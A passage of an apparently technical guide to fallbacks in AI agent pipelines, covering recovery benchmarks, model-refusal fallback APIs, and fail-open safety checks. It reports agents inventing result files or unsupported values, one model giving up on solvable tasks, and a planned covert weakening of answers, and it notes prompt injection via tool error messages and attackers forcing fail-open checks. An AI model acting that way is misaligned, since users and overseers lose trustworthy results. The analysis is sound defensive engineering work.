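AWS gives agent builders nearly the opposite advice. Its guidance lists the lack of a fallback path as a common mistake. For critical operations, it recommends falling back from the primary tool to a secondary one, then to a reduced mode, and finally to a person. It also recommends storing this order in a central tool registry so that a team can change it in one place. The guidance includes no measurements to support these recommendations.

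Much of the conflict comes from the difference in setting. Gabrielson writes about services that Amazon runs itself, where engineers can improve the main path, but the builder of the revenue pipeline can't improve someone else's exchange-rate service. The fallback also adds only one request per quarter, which won't overload a central bank's server. For a pipeline like this, a fallback chain is reasonable if somebody has confirmed that the substitute does the same job.

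The case against fallbacks is much stronger when many runs would switch at once to a service with little spare capacity. This could easily happen when a popular language model goes down, because the pipelines that use it may all move to the same second choice within seconds. That provider would then face a surge in load like the one that hit Amazon's database.

Although their headline advice differs, both sources recommend limited retries and close monitoring of how often they happen. The last step in AWS's chain, handing the task to a person, is also close to Gabrielson's advice to return the error and let the caller handle it.

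### What a fallback costs

Gabrielson's argument is mostly about outages. In pipelines, a fallback may also return a wrong result that looks right. Whether the fallback is still worthwhile depends on how often that happens and how much harm the error does.

In the earlier example, a run has ten steps that each fail 1% of the time. Without fallbacks, a failed step ends the run with an error message, which counts here as a loud failure. With fallbacks, each step has a substitute that is available 95% of the time and silently wrong in 10% of its uses. The example uses invented figures and assumes that failures are independent.

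- The chance that a step fails loudly drops from 1% to 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%.
- The chance that a step goes silently wrong rises from zero to 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095%.

| Result of the run | No fallback | With fallback | With fallback, half of outages hit both services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| Loud failure | 9.6% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Silently wrong | 0% | 0.94% | 0.45% |

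The fallback removes about 9.1 loud failures per 100 runs and adds 0.94 silent errors. It is therefore worth using only if a silent error is less than about ten times as harmful as a loud failure.

Each time the pipeline uses the substitute, it avoids one loud failure and has a probability *q* of producing a silent error. If a loud failure does harm *L* and a silent error does harm *S*, the fallback is worth having when *q* × *S* < *L*, or *S* < *L*/*q*. When *q* is 10%, this means a silent error must be less than ten times as harmful as a loud failure. The limit is fifty times when *q* is 2%, and a little over three times when it is 30%. The failure rate and the number of steps affect how much is at stake, but they hardly affect whether the fallback is worth having.

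If the revenue pipeline stops with an error, someone might have to spend 15 minutes looking up the rate by hand. The fallback is then worth using if sending the finance director a wrong figure does less harm than losing two and a half hours of work. It may well do more, in which case the pipeline should stop, or at least name the substitute rate in the email.

The last column of the table assumes that half of all outages take down both services, perhaps because they share a data centre. The fallback then rescues about half as many runs and causes about half as many silent errors, so the break-even point stays near ten. But it takes just as much work to write, test and maintain, so a fallback that was barely worth building before no longer is.

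A problem that affects both services can also make the substitute less accurate. Suppose both take their rates from the same upstream feed and the feed stalls. The main service detects the problem and returns an error, while the substitute keeps serving yesterday's rate. The relevant *q* is the substitute's error rate during such outages, which may be much higher than on an ordinary day. If it is 20%, the break-even point falls to five.

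A fallback can also set off a wider outage, as happened at Amazon. If one use in 1,000 does this, and the outage does as much harm as 200 lost runs, each use adds an average harm equal to 0.2 loud failures, and the break-even point drops from ten to eight.

The procedure starts with retries partly because they avoid this trade-off. If retrying works for half of the failed steps, the pipeline uses the substitute half as often, and silent errors fall from 0.94% to about 0.47% of runs.

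### ToolMaze: can a model choose the right response?

The calculation assumes that fixed code picks the response. A model that picks for itself may retry a dead service, ignore a good substitute or carry on after it should have stopped. ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, tests this with 270 simulated tools, modelled on real services in areas such as travel and finance, and 400 tasks at four levels of complexity:

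| Level | Ways around a failed tool |
|---|---|
| C1 | None: the task is a single chain of steps |
| C2 | Another tool, or a short series of tools, can replace one step |
| C3 | One series of tools can replace a different series |
| C4 | Several such choices occur in the same task |

Before any test, a program lists every valid route through each task, so the researchers know whether a way around a fault exists and how many calls it needs. Each task runs once without faults and once with each of the four kinds of fault, which makes 2,000 test cases. Where a step has alternatives, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, so an agent can't avoid it by luck.

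Nine models took the tests with an ordinary prompt, which told them to complete every part of the task and didn't mention failures. They then repeated the faulted tasks with a failure-aware prompt, which warned that tools may fail and told them to check whether results made sense and to stop and report if no approach worked. The table shows the share of tasks that three of the models completed correctly, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the failure-aware one.

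| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 69.8% | 71.3% |
| Explicit, transient | 49.0% → 75.5% | 68.0% → 71.3% | 59.8% → 65.3% |
| Explicit, permanent | 27.0% → 39.5% | 34.8% → 46.8% | 30.0% → 42.5% |
| Silent, transient | 5.8% → 27.8% | 12.0% → 25.5% | 6.8% → 43.3% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% → 25.3% | 9.8% → 19.8% | 9.0% → 34.0% |

With the failure-aware prompt, these models did almost as well with explicit transient errors as with no faults. Permanent errors were much harder to handle, and silent faults were harder still. The silent faults in ToolMaze are fairly blatant because Zhu and colleagues required that common sense be enough to detect them. For example, a tool might return a negative stock count or a booking confirmation without a booking number. Wrong values that look plausible would presumably do more damage.

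These gains are attractive because adding a prompt takes very little work. But Zhu and colleagues used the failure-aware prompt only on tasks with faults, so its effect on fault-free tasks is unknown. The prompt may lead a model to reject good results.

For silent faults that pass quickly, a harness can retry calls even when it detects no error. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that sends every call twice and uses the second reply. On faults that cleared within one or two calls, it did better than SilentGuard, which withholds results that fail its checks. However, sending every call twice doubles the number of calls and doesn't help with permanent faults.

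### Stopping too late and stopping too early

In the C1 tasks, models rarely stopped when they should have. With the ordinary prompt, none of the nine models ended the task correctly in more than 9% of cases after a permanent explicit error, partly because the prompt required them to complete everything. With the failure-aware prompt, the figure rose to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

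Permission to stop may make a model stop too readily. Zhu and colleagues also measured a recovery rate, which is how often an agent that encountered a fault responded to it correctly. For permanent explicit errors with the failure-aware prompt, GPT-5.5's recovery rate was 86% at C1, where it should stop, but only 5% at C3, where another route was open. With the ordinary prompt, the C3 rate was 11%. These rates fit that explanation but don't prove it on their own.

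Larger models were better at the tasks but only slightly better at recovery. Across the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 17.9 percentage points higher on fault-free tasks and a recovery rate 4.9 points higher. With only six models from different makers, this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training, and the trend has clear exceptions. For example, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters completed 42.0% of the fault-free tasks, while the version with 35 billion completed 41.5%.

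All nine models now have successors. The closest evidence on newer models comes from Dip and colleagues, who found that unguarded GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers in 70.2% of faulted runs, nearly as often as the open models did. Their test was harsher than ToolMaze because the faulty responses they used contained nothing visibly wrong.

### PlanBench-XL: when only a long way round is left

ToolMaze tasks need only a handful of tools. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a simulated retail company with 1,665 tools, too many to show a model at once. The agent has to search for the tools it needs, and each of the 327 tasks requires at least five different calls. The researchers then blocked some of the useful tools, so that an agent searching for one got a replacement that returned an error, a wrong value or an answer to a different question. For example, a tool for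 checking refunds might report the refund status as "tuna". At least one route to the answer always remained open.

GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks when nothing was blocked, about 30% when one route remained, and 11.4% when the only remaining route was the longest. The last figure reflects the length of the detour as well as the faults. Of the replacement types, wrong values did the most harm. Agents passed a wrong value to a later tool call in 42.2% of cases but never passed on an error message.

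In failed runs with blocking, 71.1% of unproductive calls came after the agent's searches had already found a valid tool that would have moved the task forward. When an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep looking, up to five times per task, but most models gained less than five percentage points. A real pipeline couldn't do this because it can't identify which answers are wrong.

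The models differed sharply in how their failed runs ended:

| Model | Most common ending with blocked tools | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | States that it cannot find the answer | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Keeps searching without result | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gives an unsupported value as the answer | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Gives an unsupported value as the answer | 71.7% |

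Liu and colleagues count all of these as failures, and GPT-5.4 did give up on tasks that its prompt described as solvable. But some of these failures are worse for a business than others. If a silent error costs ten times as much as a loud failure, a model that gives up too early may cost the business less than one that solves a few more tasks but makes up answers to the rest. A builder who chooses a model by its success rate alone will miss this difference.

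### Giving the model a map of alternatives

A harness can make the model's choice easier by listing the options. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added faults to existing tests of customer-service and other tool-using agents. In some episodes a retry could work, in others the agent had to switch tools, and in others no route remained. The faults lowered the success rate in 69 of the 70 pairings of seven models with ten sets of tasks, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The test was severe, since even calls outside the blocked routes could fail or return bad data up to 40% of the time.

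The researchers then added to the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-4B, a map of which tools could replace which, rules for retrying and for handing over to a person, and estimates from earlier runs of how often an agent had recovered from each error. On retail tasks with faults, this raised the success rate from 20.1% to 36.9%. Training the model on tasks with faults, without the added information at test time, raised it only to 26.4%. Combining the two raised it to 40.8%, still well below the 64.3% that the untrained model achieved without faults.

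The result fits the earlier finding by Panthi and Abdelfattah that a warning helped mainly because it listed other tools. It suggests that a builder should write down the alternatives before trying to train a better agent. The estimates improved after every run because the test showed whether the run had succeeded. This may be hard to copy in a live pipeline, which often has no such check.

Chen and colleagues can't show whether the map helps an agent stop at the right time. They used the episodes with no remaining route only in training, because the underlying tests give no credit for stopping. They also decided against a separate reward for stopping, since it might have taught the model to give up too soon.

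### How the same error can lead to different choices

The position of an error message in the conversation can change what a model does next. The message normally appears inside the tool's result. Woo and colleagues compared this with a note from the harness that named the failed call, quoted the error and sometimes added a sentence of advice, for example that a retry should succeed. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

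When the error appeared in its usual place without advice, five of the six models in the main experiment retried the call after a transient error at most 37% of the time, and one of those five never did. When the note replaced the failed call in the record, the same five models almost always made the right choice after transient and fixable errors. The advice states the correct action, so the tests with advice measure whether models follow it, not whether they can diagnose a fault.

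Removing the failed call from the record made Llama models much less likely to stop after an unrecoverable error. Llama 3.3 70B stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary message, but in only 2% when the note replaced the failed call. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, even the instruction "Do not call any tool again" didn't help. Both models stopped almost every time when the record kept the failed call and the note followed it as a new user message. For the other models, keeping or removing the call made almost no difference on average.

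Woo and colleagues built the safer version into the software that runs the model and tested it on ToolMaze. Success on tasks with explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from transient faults. The change had no measurable effect on Kraishan's multi-step tasks.

The harness had to infer the error type from the wording of the error, and it gave correct advice for only 29.8% of the explicit errors in ToolMaze, wrong advice for 3.9%, and no advice for the rest. When it was given the exact error type, the success rate was another 17 to 19 points higher, even though the advice still went into the ordinary tool result. So a harness that has the reason a call failed should include it in plain words, and where the message appears matters less.

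The note may be most useful for getting an agent to stop. In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the note, it made up a result file in two of six runs with Qwen3-8B and three of six with Qwen3-32B. With the note, it reported the problem after a single request in all 12 runs and never wrote a file.

Such a note is dangerous if it advises retrying a payment or an email, unless the harness has confirmed that repeating the action is safe. The note also copies the tool's error text into a user message. Models tend to treat user messages as more authoritative than tool results, so a malicious service could put instructions for the agent in its error message.

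## Checking that a substitute does the same job

Whether a fallback is worth having depends largely on *q*, the chance that the substitute returns a wrong result without reporting an error. A builder can estimate *q*, and often reduce it, before the first outage. A substitute may accept the same request as the original tool and return the same fields, but the numbers in those fields may measure something else.

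### What to compare

| Item | Example of a difference in the revenue pipeline |
|---|---|
| Units and direction | The main service quotes euros per dollar, and the central bank quotes dollars per euro |
| Coverage | The main service quotes 160 currencies and the central bank 30, so some sales drop out of the total |
| Freshness | The central bank publishes once per working day, so a run on Sunday gets Friday's rate |
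| Precision | The substitute rounds 0.9049 to 0.90, which takes €2,450 off a conversion of $500,000 |
| Permissions | The backup sales database needs an administrator's login, which can also delete orders |
| Side effects | The main mail tool saves a draft for a person to send, and the substitute sends it at once |
| Terms of use | The substitute's free plan forbids commercial use |

A builder can find differences in units, coverage, freshness and precision by comparing the substitute's results with the original's. Differences in permissions, side effects and terms of use don't show up in the results, so somebody has to read the account settings, the documentation and the contract to find them.

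The right choice also depends on what the figure is for. If the finance department converts sales at the exchange rate on the last day of the quarter, today's rate is wrong even though it is more recent.

Terms of use can rule out a substitute that is otherwise as good or better. When Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required all requests and answers to be stored for 30 days. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports, citing The Verge, that Microsoft restricted the model internally because it used Anthropic's other models under rules that allow no storage. A pipeline that switched from one of those models to Fable 5 would get an answer in the usual format but break the no-storage rule.

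### An exchange rate quoted the other way round

Suppose a customer owes $50,000 and the main service returns a rate of 0.92 euros per dollar. The conversion step multiplies and gets €46,000. The service then goes down, and the pipeline switches to a central bank that publishes about 1.087 dollars per euro. The pipeline should now divide by the rate. If it still multiplies, it gets about €54,350 instead of €46,000.

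Both rates pass every type check because they are positive decimal numbers in a field called `rate`, and both fall inside the allowed range of 0.7 to 1.3 from the earlier example. But the customer's bill is €8,348 too high.

Using an exchange rate the wrong way round is hardest to notice when the two currencies are close in value, because the mistake multiplies the result by 1/*r*², where *r* is the correct rate. At a rate of 0.98, the result is only 4.1% too high. At 0.92 it is 18.1% too high, just under the 20% change that triggers human review in the revenue pipeline. At 0.90 it would be 23.5% too high and would trigger the review. With yen, at around 150 to the dollar, the result would be too small by a factor of 22,500, and anyone would notice.

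The division belongs in the node that fetches the central bank's rate, so that every source passes on euros per dollar. If the division is in the shared conversion step, that step needs a record of where each rate came from, and a stored rate from last week could be in either form. Renaming the field `eur_per_usd` makes the mistake easier to spot in the code, but the program will still accept a value of 1.087.

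### Comparing both sources on past inputs

The most direct test is to ask both services for the exchange rate on about 250 past working days and compare the answers. The pattern of differences often shows the cause. If the two rates multiply to about 1 every day, one of them is inverted. A constant ratio, such as 100, suggests different units. If one service always matches the other's figure from the day before, it is a day late. Gaps show missing coverage, and small scattered differences usually come from rounding or from the time of day at which each service takes its rate.

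The number of comparisons limits what they can show. If *n* independent comparisons show no mismatch, the true mismatch rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. That upper bound is 1.2% for 250 comparisons, but about 14% for 20. Showing that the mismatch rate is no higher than 2% takes about 150 comparisons with no mismatch.

Even then, the estimate applies only to inputs like those in the sample. In the summer of 2022 a euro was worth about a dollar, so a comparison limited to those months could miss an inverted rate. A sample of ordinary days also provides little information about outages that affect both services. Agreement between two sources doesn't show that either is correct, since both can be wrong in the same way.

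The test takes a few hours and may require a paid plan for historical data, and the builder has to repeat it when either service changes. It works only for tools that read data without changing anything. Replaying 250 customer emails to check that a substitute mail service sends each one once would email those customers again, so tools that take actions need a test account, which may not behave exactly like the live one.

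### Tolerances, conditions and approval

When a comparison turns up differences, the person who uses the result should decide how large a difference is acceptable in the final figure, because later steps can magnify a small one. In the earlier example, the main service's rate was 0.90 and the central bank's was 0.88, a difference of 2.2%. If the company has costs of €430,000, the first rate gives sales of €450,000 and a profit of €20,000, while the second gives sales of €440,000 and a profit of €10,000.

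A tolerance is easy to agree on, although a very tight one will reject good substitutes. Any error within the tolerance passes the check. For example, a substitute that is always 0.4% low will pass a 0.5% tolerance every quarter and understate every total.

A tolerance helps choose a substitute, but the pipeline also needs checks that run each time it uses one. A precondition states what must be true before the call, and a postcondition states what must be true of the result. ToolGate, mentioned earlier, attaches such conditions to each tool. For the central bank's rate they might be:

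```
fetch_bank_rate
    before:     the bank quotes this currency
                the requested date is a working day
    after:      reply.base == "EUR" and reply.quote == "USD"
                reply.date == requested date
                1 / reply.rate is within 5% of the last accepted rate
    passes on:  1 / reply.rate, in euros per dollar
```

The line that compares currency labels is the most useful one here, because the 5% rule isn't enough for currencies near parity. But some services return a number without labels, so the program has nothing to compare. Somebody also has to write and update the conditions for each tool, and the conditions cover only the differences that person thought of.

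Substitutes can be approved in advance and recorded in a list for each tool, along with the purposes they are good enough for, the tolerance, the person who approved them and the next review date. The harness then blocks anything not on the list, which prevents a model from picking its own replacement in the middle of a run or writing a mock service that returns invented data. Approval takes reviewers' time, and a run has to stop when no substitute has been approved, even if a suitable one exists. Providers can also change their tools after approval, so an entry without a review date becomes less reliable over time.

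### When the substitute is another model

Checking a substitute is harder when the pipeline replaces the language model itself. The new model accepts the same messages and returns text in the same form, but there is usually no single correct text to compare it with. Kraishan found that two runs of the same model also differ, so a builder has to check whether the outputs of the two models differ more than the outputs of two runs of one model.

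At a minimum, the builder needs to know which model answered. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes how a request can pass from one model to another. Many of these models have classifiers, separate AI systems that check for possible misuse and can decline a request. A declined request returns the success code 200, but the harness can recognise it by its `stop_reason` of `refusal`.

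By default, the harness receives only the refusal. To have another model answer, the builder adds a `fallbacks` setting to the request. If its value is `default`, Anthropic chooses the second model based on the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology. For some areas Anthropic recommends no model, so the refusal stands. The builder can also list up to three models, which the API tries in order. Anthropic must permit each one as a fallback for the requested model. Anthropic suggests listing models for builders who want to use one they have already qualified for their application, which means they approve the substitute in advance.

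Only a classifier's decision to decline triggers the switch. If the requested model is overloaded, has reached its rate limit or returns a server error, the API returns that error and doesn't try another model. A builder who wants a second model during outages has to write that fallback separately.

If Claude Fable 5 declines a request and Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers it, the `model` field in the response names Opus 4.8. A `fallback` block in the content names both models and gives the policy area if there is one. The `usage.iterations` field lists every attempt, with a `message` entry for Fable 5 and a `fallback_message` entry for Opus 4.8.

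For about an hour, the API keeps a record of which model took over the conversation and can send later requests straight to that model, to avoid paying for an attempt that would probably fail again. Those responses have no `fallback` block because no model declined the request. A harness that counts `fallback` blocks would therefore record one answer from Opus 4.8 and miss all the others. The record isn't guaranteed to last, so the API may try Fable 5 again at any turn.

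If Fable 5 declines a request while Opus 4.8 is overloaded or over its rate limit, the API returns the refusal without trying Opus 4.8 and names a model that the harness can call directly. Builders therefore need enough capacity on the second model for the requests they expect Fable 5 to refuse. Amazon's fallback database had a similar weakness, but here the request ends in a refusal that the harness can detect.

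With Opus 4.8 as the only fallback, the possible responses are these:

| What happened | `stop_reason` | `model` | `fallback` block | `fallback_message` entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 answered | Normal | Fable 5 | No | No |
| Fable 5 declined, Opus 4.8 answered | Normal | Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| A later turn went straight to Opus 4.8 | Normal | Opus 4.8 | No | Yes |
| Fable 5 declined, Opus 4.8 was overloaded | Refusal | Fable 5 | No | No |

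If Opus 4.8 declines as well, the response contains a `fallback_message` entry but no answer, so the harness has to read `stop_reason` too.

A single answer can also contain text from both models. If the classifier triggers partway through a streamed answer, Opus 4.8 continues from what Fable 5 has already written. The start of the response already lists Fable 5 as the model, so the harness has to get the second model's name from the `fallback` block or the list of attempts at the end.

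According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which covers Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the classifiers that trigger a switch check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A pipeline could therefore change models because of a document it fetched rather than the user's request. The chat applications display a notice and label the answer with the model's name, but in a pipeline nobody sees a label unless the harness records it. The `fallbacks` setting also doesn't carry over to model calls made inside a tool, so each of those calls needs its own setting.

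### Why an evaluation needs a record for every task

When two models each handle part of a test, the total score doesn't measure either model alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 gives results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with Opus 4.8 taking over in 20.9% of trials.

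If the switches had happened on random trials, and Opus 4.8 had done as well on them as it usually does, the combined score would have been about 86.9% (0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7). The actual score was 2.6 points lower. This may be due to chance, or the classifiers may pick out harder tasks, or switching models partway through a task may hurt performance. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of which model produced which answers in each trial.

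The effect is much larger in other tests. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5's successor with two Opus models as fallbacks (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). On its SRE Bench, 195 of the 262 tasks involved a fallback. Vals AI published the first two scores below, and the other two follow from its figures.

| What counts | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, whichever model answered | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
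| All tasks, with those involving a fallback marked as failed | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
| Only tasks that Fable 5.1 handled alone | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |
| Only tasks that involved a fallback | 32 of 195 | 16.4% |

The 22.9% is what a customer who uses fallbacks can expect, and the 10.7% is closer to what a customer without them would get. The 41.8% is Fable 5.1's result on the 67 tasks that its classifiers let through. It doesn't measure the model's ability on the whole test, because the classifiers don't choose tasks at random and those 67 may be easier.

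A model's rank can depend heavily on whether a benchmark accepts fallback answers or counts refusals as failures. In Vals AI's tests, the original Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions with fallback answers and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that the higher score ranked second and the lower one 94th.

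The same article gives results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, that are hard to reconcile. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks Opus 4.8 took over, for a combined 22.0%. Fable 5 reportedly refused about 35% of tasks. If Opus 4.8 had taken over that share, the combined rate should be about 21.0%, whereas 22.0% implies it took over only about 15%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and takeovers differently, and publishing the result for each task would settle it. They had to search the logs for takeovers because Anthropic's coding tool recorded each one as a separate event and not in the answer.

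Summary figures for how often fallbacks occur can also be misleading. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, found fallbacks in about 8% of tasks in its June test of Fable 5. In September, it reported that other models had produced about 4% of the output tokens (the short pieces of text that models generate) for Fable 5.1. These figures don't show that fallbacks became half as common, because the first is a share of tasks and the second is a share of text.

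Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, keeps the records these comparisons need. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, it stores the requested model, the model that answered and the number of fallbacks for each sample. Without a fallback, a refused task typically scores zero, the same as a failed attempt, so Inspect has an option to turn refusals into errors. The institute's documentation also states that the API doesn't report the policy area once a fallback has answered, but Anthropic's documentation now shows it in the `fallback` block. An evaluator should check a real response before relying on either page.

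A record that identifies a model only by name can mislead. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after its launch and later restored it with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the re-released model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on a test of professional-services work barely changed (43.6% to 43.3%). Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which sends more harmless debugging requests to Opus 4.8. A team that had approved Fable 5 for debugging in June would have been using a weaker debugging service under the same name, so the record should also include the date and which model answered.

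### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with two kinds of restriction. Under one, Opus 4.8 answered instead when classifiers flagged a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened.

Fable 5 would give less effective answers to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage from the system card, which states that these limits "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal state or using small amounts of extra training, and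 expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

None of the disclosure methods described above would have revealed these limits. Fable 5 wrote the answers, so the `model` field would have been correct, and there would have been no `fallback` block because no switch took place. An evaluator could have found the weakness only by comparing the answers with those of an unrestricted model.

Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reproduces the company's explanation for hiding it. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which let it release the model sooner with very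 few false positives.

The objections came within hours. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model which becomes less intelligent without the user being told is "categorically misaligned". He wrote that he could no longer trust it for his own work, and asked why Anthropic didn't use a visible classifier here as it did for cybersecurity and biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that others worried academic researchers wouldn't be able to test the model properly.

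The 0.03% figure is only a partial answer to them. It means the direct harm was small, but a researcher who got a poor answer about training a model could not tell whether it had been weakened, so every answer in that field was open to doubt.

Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, the day after the launch, and called it "the wrong tradeoff". Requests that its classifiers flag as frontier model development now go visibly to an Opus model in the chat applications. The API refuses them and gives a reason, unless the builder has set up a fallback. A spokesperson said the change might cause more false positives while the company refined the classifiers (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

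Visible safeguards are probably still better for someone running a pipeline, even if they interfere with more legitimate requests. A harness can send a visible refusal to another branch, but it can't respond to a weakened answer it hasn't detected. By the earlier reasoning, visible safeguards that interfere with ten times as many legitimate requests are still preferable if a hidden failure does more than ten times the harm of a visible one.

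Commentators still disagree about the restriction itself. Willison would prefer Anthropic to drop it entirely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thinks Anthropic can legitimately keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, and sees the secrecy as the serious mistake. Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it didn't fully repair the broken trust.

Some reports treated the two kinds of restriction as one. The system card disclosed the hidden limits and ruled out rerouting for them, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* states that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that the documentation didn't disclose this. Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a company blog post, also describes silent swaps to Opus 4.8. A team that relied on these accounts would search its logs for unexpected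 answers from Opus 4.8. It would find the openly redirected requests but miss the weakened answers, because the logs would correctly attribute those to Fable 5.

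## When the unavailable service is a safety or permission check

Some steps only decide whether the run may continue. A content filter looks for forbidden text, a permission lookup confirms that a recipient may see a document, a fraud check scores a payment, a test suite tests new code, and a person approves an action. When such a check can't run, the pipeline fails open if it proceeds anyway and fails closed if it stops. A missing exchange rate leaves a visible gap in the revenue email, but the email looks the same whether a check passed or never ran.

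### How a check becomes optional

Many harnesses catch errors from every tool call so that one broken tool doesn't end the run. That is reasonable for a step that fetches background information, but the same rule makes a check optional:

```
verdict = call(check_total)     # returns None on any error
if verdict == "reject":
    stop()
send_email()
```

The check can approve, reject or give no answer, and this code tests only for a rejection. During an outage `verdict` is None, so the email goes out. Changing the condition to `verdict != "approve"` makes the step fail closed. The two versions behave identically whenever the check works, so the difference shows up only in tests where the check is down.

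Once a circuit breaker blocks calls to a failing check, no run gets an answer from it, and code like this skips the check for all of them. Similarly, a request for human approval that expires unanswered should not count as approval.

### Browsers and revoked certificates

Web browser developers faced this choice long before AI pipeline developers did. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority. If someone steals the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate. For years, browsers checked for revocation by querying the authority's server during the connection, and most accepted the certificate if the server didn't respond.

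Browser makers had practical reasons for failing open. If browsers had required a response to every revocation check, an outage at one certificate authority would have made every site using its certificates unreachable. Hotel and airport networks often block all traffic until the user logs in, including the revocation check for the login page. A browser that required a response would not have loaded that page, and its users would probably have switched to another browser.

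Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome at Google, argued in 2012 that the online revocation check was nearly worthless. To misuse a revoked certificate, an attacker normally has to control part of the network between the user and the site, and can usually block the revocation request from there too. Langley compared the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. The check could still help when an attacker controlled the route to the site and not the route to the authority, but that was a small benefit for a delay on many new connections. Google turned the online checks off by default in Chrome.

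The replacements download revocation data in advance instead of asking a server at the moment of decision. Chrome downloads a list of selected revocations, and since 2025 desktop Firefox has downloaded a compressed record of revoked certificates across the web. An attacker who blocks the download leaves the browser with its previous list, which still covers earlier revocations.

Certificates also expire sooner. Their maximum lifetime fell from 398 to 200 days in March 2026 and is due to reach 47 days in 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large free certificate authority, shut down its online revocation service in 2025 and now offers certificates that last about six days. Expiry fails closed without a revocation server, because a certificate stops working unless someone renews it. A pipeline can similarly give an agent permissions that expire after an hour.

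### Outages caused on purpose

The certificate case is an example of a general weakness. If a system takes a weaker branch when a service is down, anyone who can cause the outage can choose that branch. Any condition that stops the check from responding is enough, and outsiders can influence some of those conditions, such as load, without breaking into the check.

Uptime figures hide this risk because they treat outages as accidents. Suppose a check catches every harmful request while it is running, is down 0.5% of the time, and fails open. One request in 1,000 is harmful. If outages are random, about 5 harmful requests per million get through. If a tenth of the harmful requests come from people who can take the check down when they want to, the rate is

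0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.005) ≈ 105 per million,

which is 21 times as high. Uptime may hardly change, since a few seconds at the right moment are enough.

The fallback branch may also use a weaker method rather than skip the check entirely. Browsers used to retry failed encrypted connections with an older protocol, because some servers handled the newer ones badly. In 2014, Bodo Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz of Google showed that someone who could disrupt connections could force a browser down to SSL 3.0, a protocol from 1996, and recover parts of the encrypted traffic. Browser makers then dropped SSL 3.0. A new signal also let browsers mark a retry as a downgrade, so that a server supporting a newer protocol could refuse it. Pipelines can similarly label results from a substitute method so that a later step can reject them.

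### Skipped checks in GitHub Actions

A check can also drop out with no outage at all, because the tool that runs the workflow skips it. On GitHub, the owner of a repository can list checks that must pass before anyone merges a change. GitHub Actions, its automation service, runs many of these checks as jobs grouped into workflows. A skipped job can satisfy a required check, as GitHub's *Status checks* states outright. The result depends on why the job didn't run, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*:

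| Reason | Result | Does it block the merge? |
|---|---|---|
| A condition on the job was false | The job reports success | No |
| A job it depends on failed | GitHub skips the job | Possibly not |
| A file filter, branch filter or commit message skipped the whole workflow | The check stays pending | Yes |

The middle row is the most dangerous. Suppose a security scan depends on the build, and the owner has made only the scan a required check. If the build fails, GitHub skips the scan, and the change may be merged without either. GitHub recommends the condition `always()`, which starts a job whatever happened to the jobs before it. Starting the job isn't enough by itself, since it also has to fail when an earlier result is missing. One required job can do this for all the others:

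```
gate:
  if: always()
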